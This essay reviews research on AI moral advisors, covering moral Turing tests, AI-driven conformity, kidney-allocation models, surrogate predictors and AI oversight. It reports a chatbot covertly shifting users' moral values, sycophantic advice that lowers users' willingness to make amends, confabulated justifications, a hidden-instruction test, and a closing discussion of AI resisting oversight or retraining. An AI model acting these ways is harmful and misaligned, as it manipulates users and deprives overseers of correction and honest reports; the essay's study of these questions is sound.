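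*Implementing a Cognitively Grounded Artificial Moral Advisor* credits this proposal with shifting research from machines that decide moral questions to machines that advise on them. Critics think it still gives the machine too much authority. *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* describes the view that an adviser should challenge people's assumptions and leave the verdict to them. Such an adviser would ask the surgeon whether he would still choose patient A if he disliked her, but wouldn't recommend a patient. Giubilini and Savulescu are less cautious, and hope their adviser might even become a "persuader".

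With today's chatbots, unlike this design, users seldom state their values first, so much of the moral outlook behind the advice comes from the developer's training.

### What high ratings show

*Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024) compared a chatbot's moral judgments with people's. The original Turing test asks whether people can tell a machine's conversation from a person's. In this version, people first said which of two moral judgments was better, without knowing that a machine had written one of them.

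The survey had 299 American adults, and 286 of them passed the attention checks. Each read ten pairs of short passages about why an act was or wasn't wrong. Five of the acts were harmful, such as an armed robbery, and five broke a convention, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. GPT-4 wrote one passage in each pair, and the other was the best answer from a class of 68 undergraduates.

Participants rated GPT-4's passages as more intelligent, rational, fair, trustworthy and virtuous than the human-written ones, and agreed with them more. They saw no clear difference in compassion or bias. Once they knew that a computer had written half the passages, 80% of them correctly identified the computer's passage more than half the time. Yet participants said they were fairly unwilling to ask a chatbot for moral advice.

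The ratings show that GPT-4 explained itself better than undergraduates did, but they don't show that its moral judgments were right. Armed robbery is obviously wrong, so the participants were mostly comparing explanations. GPT-4's explanations were also longer, averaging 405 characters against the undergraduates' 324.

Raters can also make the same moral mistake as the machine. In *Black Box Deployed*, Brophy (2025) imagines a model trained on American texts from before the Civil War. Such a model might condemn Huckleberry Finn for helping Jim escape from slavery, and many white readers of the time would have rated that judgment highly.

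A harder test, one that doesn't depend on the raters' morals, would check whether the facts in the advice are true and whether the verdict stays the same when researchers change a detail that shouldn't matter, such as the robber's name. A model that fails is a bad adviser, but its verdicts could be consistently wrong even if it passes.

### Advice that changes minds

*A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) tests whether an AI can sway people's moral judgments. It adapts Solomon Asch's experiments, in which people gave plainly wrong answers about the lengths of lines because everyone else in the room had. 165 people judged moral dilemmas after seeing answers that went against widely accepted norms, given by a human majority, an AI that answered briefly, or an AI that also gave reasons. The AI that gave reasons swayed people about as much as the human majority did.

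A chatbot's influence on moral judgments can last. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 people rated moral scenarios, then discussed four of them with a chatbot told to make their judgments stricter or more lenient and four with a neutral one. The first chatbot shifted their judgments in the intended direction, with effect sizes (Cohen's d) of 0.74 to 1.58, where 0.8 usually counts as large. Two weeks later, the effects had grown to between 1.04 and 2.07. The neutral chatbot didn't change their judgments. Participants found the two chatbots equally likable and convincing, and didn't notice that one was trying to persuade them.

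The sample was small, and people's views about punishment didn't change, so the effect may not have extended to everything they would do about a wrong. The persuasive chatbot was also instructed to persuade, so the experiment is better evidence of how a developer could influence its users than of how an ordinary chatbot affects them.

Ordinary chatbots tend to have the opposite fault, sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 people. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who got sycophantic answers became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the answers as better and trusted the chatbot more.

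That last result is another reason to distrust user ratings. A man who missed his sister's wedding for a work trip may want to hear that she is overreacting. Telling him so will please him and make him less likely to apologize, and if a developer trains the system on user ratings, it will give more advice like this.

An adviser that starts from the user's values is especially prone to this problem because it has only the user's account. It could ask the man how his sister would tell the story before it comments on who was right. The surgeon's adviser could have him name a patient first and then give the best case for each of the others. These experiments included neither safeguard.

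### Predicting the surgeon's better judgment

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg would offer the surgeon a prediction of what he himself would choose if he were rested, informed and fair. Their method goes like this:

1. Ask the public, doctors and hospital administrators which facts about patients should affect who gets a kidney, and which shouldn't.
2. Tidy the list, add any facts that ethicists consider relevant, and have new participants check it.
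3. Show people pairs of patients in which these facts conflict, and let them choose a patient or flip a coin.
4. Train a model to predict each person's choices, and test it on choices it hasn't seen.
5. Correct the model for ignorance, confusion and bias.

In early surveys, most people said that urgency, time on the waiting list and the chance of success should count, but that race, gender, religion and wealth should not. They disagreed about whether criminal records and dependants should count.

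The method doesn't require anyone to choose a moral theory first. Because the model uses facts that people recognise as reasons, the surgeon can see why it predicts he will prefer one patient over another.

The fifth step is the hardest. To measure the effect of ignorance, the researchers would give some participants more information and see whether their choices changed. To detect confusion, they would vary the number of facts people saw. Someone who gives great weight to drinking when comparing patients on nine facts, but not on three, may be overwhelmed. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg admit that this is hard to distinguish from a sensible response to context.

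The correction also depends on moral judgments. Suppose the surgeon ranks a patient lower after learning that she was once convicted of assault. He is better informed, but whether his judgment is better depends on whether a criminal record should matter, and the people surveyed disagreed about that. Nobody can fully check the prediction either, because nobody can observe what he would choose with every confusion and bias removed.

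Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg want the surgeon to use the prediction only as a check on his own choice. If the two match, he can be more confident, and if they don't, he should think again or call the ethics committee if there is time. "The doctor still has to decide," they write. This is sensible if he chooses before he sees the prediction. They think the fear that people would lose their skill at moral judgment is overblown, but they have no trial to support this.

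They would also combine individual models to represent a whole community, an idea they call "artificial improved democracy". A public hospital has good reason to find out what its public thinks. But if the model correctly predicts that most people would put heavy drinkers last, the hospital still has to ask whether that is fair.

### Machines that don't hesitate

In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2026), Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues tested whether language models already choose between patients as people do. They showed each model 14 pairs of patients, 60 times each, with the patients differing in age, drinking or number of dependants. People chose the less popular patient in 17.3% of their answers, while the models departed from their own usual choice in only 0.2% to 6.2% of theirs. When the researchers added the option of flipping a coin, the models rarely chose it, while people chose it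 much more often.

One model asked 60 times is bound to give less varied answers than 60 people, but Dickerson and colleagues argue that this is the relevant comparison because a hospital would use one model repeatedly.

In a second test, 289 people generally gave more weight to a patient's age than to drinking habits, while many models did the reverse. Two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, regardless of how ill that patient was or how much they drank. Some choices also depended on the order in which the patients were described, which plainly shouldn't matter. When the researchers described patient B before patient A, Claude 3.5 Haiku changed its preferred patient in about a third of the pairs.

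The researchers collected 40 choices from each of 132 people, trained models on 30 of each person's choices and tested them on the other ten. Training raised the best model's accuracy from 58% to 77%, about the same as a simple decision tree's. With the coin flip included, accuracy rose from 45% to 66%. The trained models did flip coins, but usually in cases where people had not, and they missed more than three-quarters of the cases where people had.

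All the models tested are now old, and newer ones may choose differently. But having a single model make every choice would still be a worry. Suppose two kinds of patient need the same kidney, and surgeons split 60 to 40 in favor of the first kind. If different surgeons decided 100 such cases, about 40 kidneys would go to the second kind of patient. If every hospital used one model that always made the majority's choice, those patients would get no kidneys, even though many thoughtful surgeons would have chosen them.

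The surgeons' disagreement isn't ideal either, because a patient's life then depends on who is on duty. A lottery would give both kinds of patient a chance regardless of which surgeon is working. A hospital that wants a lottery should write it into its rules for close cases, since it can't rely on a model to give uncertain answers in the right ones.

### Patients who can't say what they want

Prediction is more tempting when the patient can't speak. Suppose a man is unconscious after a stroke, and his doctors ask his wife whether he would want a ventilator. A 2006 review by Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler found that relatives and other surrogates predicted patients' wishes correctly 68% of the time. In 2024, Earp and colleagues proposed making such predictions with a language model trained on the patient's messages, records and past choices. If it were right 80% of the time, 12 more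 patients in every 100 would get the treatment they would have chosen.

One objection is that correctly predicting what someone would choose isn't the same as getting their consent. If you take a friend's car without asking, you don't have her consent, even if she would have said yes. Consent is something a person does, and it gives them control, including the freedom to refuse for a bad reason or change their mind. A doctor who can ask a conscious patient therefore can't rely on a prediction instead, however accurate it is.

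The objection is weaker for the unconscious man. He can't consent to anything, and his wife's guess isn't his consent either, so the doctors have to rely on somebody's estimate. But he may have wanted his wife to decide, even if she might guess wrong, because he trusted her or because she would have to live with the result. A system that chose the right treatment over her objection could still go against his wishes.

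The doctors could respect both wishes by showing the wife the forecast, along with how often such forecasts are wrong, and leaving the decision to her. People could also say in advance whether they want a predictor used. If the man had asked for one, following its forecast would be partly his own decision.

### Enforcing rules and making them

People seem more willing to let a machine enforce a moral rule than write one. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments on this. In the first four, participants read about a company where either an AI or a human executive checked that it met ethical standards. They liked the company better when it used the AI. For running shoes, their willingness to buy averaged 4.88 out of 7 with the AI and 4.53 with the executive. For a bank, the ratings were 5.24 and 4.21, and participants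 were less suspicious of the AI's motives.

The fifth experiment compared the two roles directly. In it, 302 Americans judged whether an AI or a person would produce more ethical results at a clothing company, using a scale where 100 was the strongest preference for the AI. They clearly preferred a person for deciding what the company's labour standards should be (an average of 34.5) and were about evenly divided over applying standards it had already adopted (46.9).

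The evidence for machine enforcers is weaker than the first four experiments suggest. In those, participants knew that executives earned more when profits rose, so the human checker had a reason to cheat. The fifth dropped the word "executive" and asked a different question, and the AI's lead disappeared. A result from the fourth experiment also counts against the researchers' explanation. They told some participants that the checker had put profit before ethics in the past, and expected this to remove the AI's advantage, but it made no difference to the gap.

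People who trust an AI's motives also overlook the managers who set it up, who may earn bonuses even though the software doesn't. If the software reports a factory only after three workers complain, whoever chose that threshold has helped decide how much forced labour goes unnoticed. Public acceptance of an arrangement, like a high rating, doesn't show that it is right.

### Ten criteria for a moral machine

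Brophy proposes ten criteria for language models that take morally important actions. He assumes that such systems understand nothing, and asks only whether they behave as a decent person would. The last column below applies his criteria to an imaginary system that allocates kidneys:

| Criterion | What the system must do | How a kidney system could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Moral concordance | Act in line with widely accepted principles | Make a choice that nobody would defend |
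| Context sensitivity | Respond to details that matter morally | Ignore a sudden change in urgency |
| Normative integrity | Keep to its values and resist bias | Change its choice when only race changes |
| Metaethical awareness | Recognise reasonable disagreement | Never report a close call |
| Systemic resilience | Withstand attacks and surprises | Obey an instruction hidden in a patient's file |
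| Trustworthiness | Earn reliance by meeting the other criteria | Fail several of the others |
| Corrigibility | Improve when people correct it | Repeat a mistake after retraining |
| Partial transparency | Give a useful account of its decisions | Give incoherent reasons |
| Functional autonomy | Do complex moral tasks without constant oversight | Ask for help too often |
| Moral imagination | Handle new dilemmas and question bad norms | Unclear |

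Some of Brophy's criteria would make good tests. For example, an engineer can hide an instruction in a file and see how the system responds. But Brophy sets no pass marks and calls the criteria "aspirational and developmental", so no system can definitely fail.

For some of the criteria, failing one can also count as meeting another. A system that breaks accepted norms fails on moral concordance, but it may be showing moral imagination. In one of Brophy's examples, a driverless bus loses its brakes and must hit either five students or a woman with a baby. He mentions minimising harm, which favours sparing the five, but he doesn't say that the other choice would fail.

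A requirement of partial transparency is too easy to satisfy. Brophy accepts "sound confabulation", a coherent justification that the system composes after making a choice and that needn't reflect what caused it. He points out that people do this too. But a hospital that suspects racial bias needs to know the real cause, and a system that marks down patients from certain postcodes could still give a coherent justification based on waiting times.

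Functional autonomy is an odd requirement for granting a system independence, because a system that refers a doubtful pair to the surgeon meets it less well than one that never consults the surgeon.

A regulator could set tests and pass marks in advance. It might show a system 1,000 pairs of patients twice, changing only their race or the order in which they appear, and reject any system that changes its choice in more than five pairs. Claude 3.5 Haiku would probably have failed. Passing would show that a system was consistent, but people would still have to decide whether its priorities were right, as Moor thought they always should.

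### Oversight before ethics

Anthropic has had to decide how far its models should act on their own moral judgment. In January 2026 it published a new constitution for its general-access Claude models, which it uses in training to explain how they should act and why. Under the constitution, Claude should generally put safety first and ethics second when aims conflict. Safety here means not undermining appropriate human oversight during the current phase of AI development.

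Because training is imperfect, a model may have mistaken beliefs or flawed values that neither people nor the model have detected. People therefore need to be able to find and correct them.

Giving priority to human oversight can make sense even if the model's values are probably good. If resisting oversight would do 99 times as much harm with flawed values as it would do good with sound ones, then by Horvitz's formula the model should resist only if its values are more than 99% likely to be good. The model's own confidence can't establish that, because a model with flawed values might be just as confident. Better methods of checking a model's values could establish it, so the priority is meant to be temporary.

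The most serious objection to human oversight of machines is that the overseers may have flawed values too. Suppose a hospital's owners tell the system that allocates its kidneys to favour patients who have given the hospital money. The system would be right to object, and overseeing the system does nothing to correct the owners.

Anthropic's approach partly answers this. The constitution specifies "appropriate" oversight and lets Claude refuse to take part in something it considers wrong, as a conscientious objector would, but it rules out resistance by means such as deception or sabotage. The kidney system could openly refuse the owners' instruction. But the owners could then retrain it until it complied, and a system that puts oversight first wouldn't try to prevent that. The patients would have to depend on a surgeon, a regulator or a court to stop the owners.
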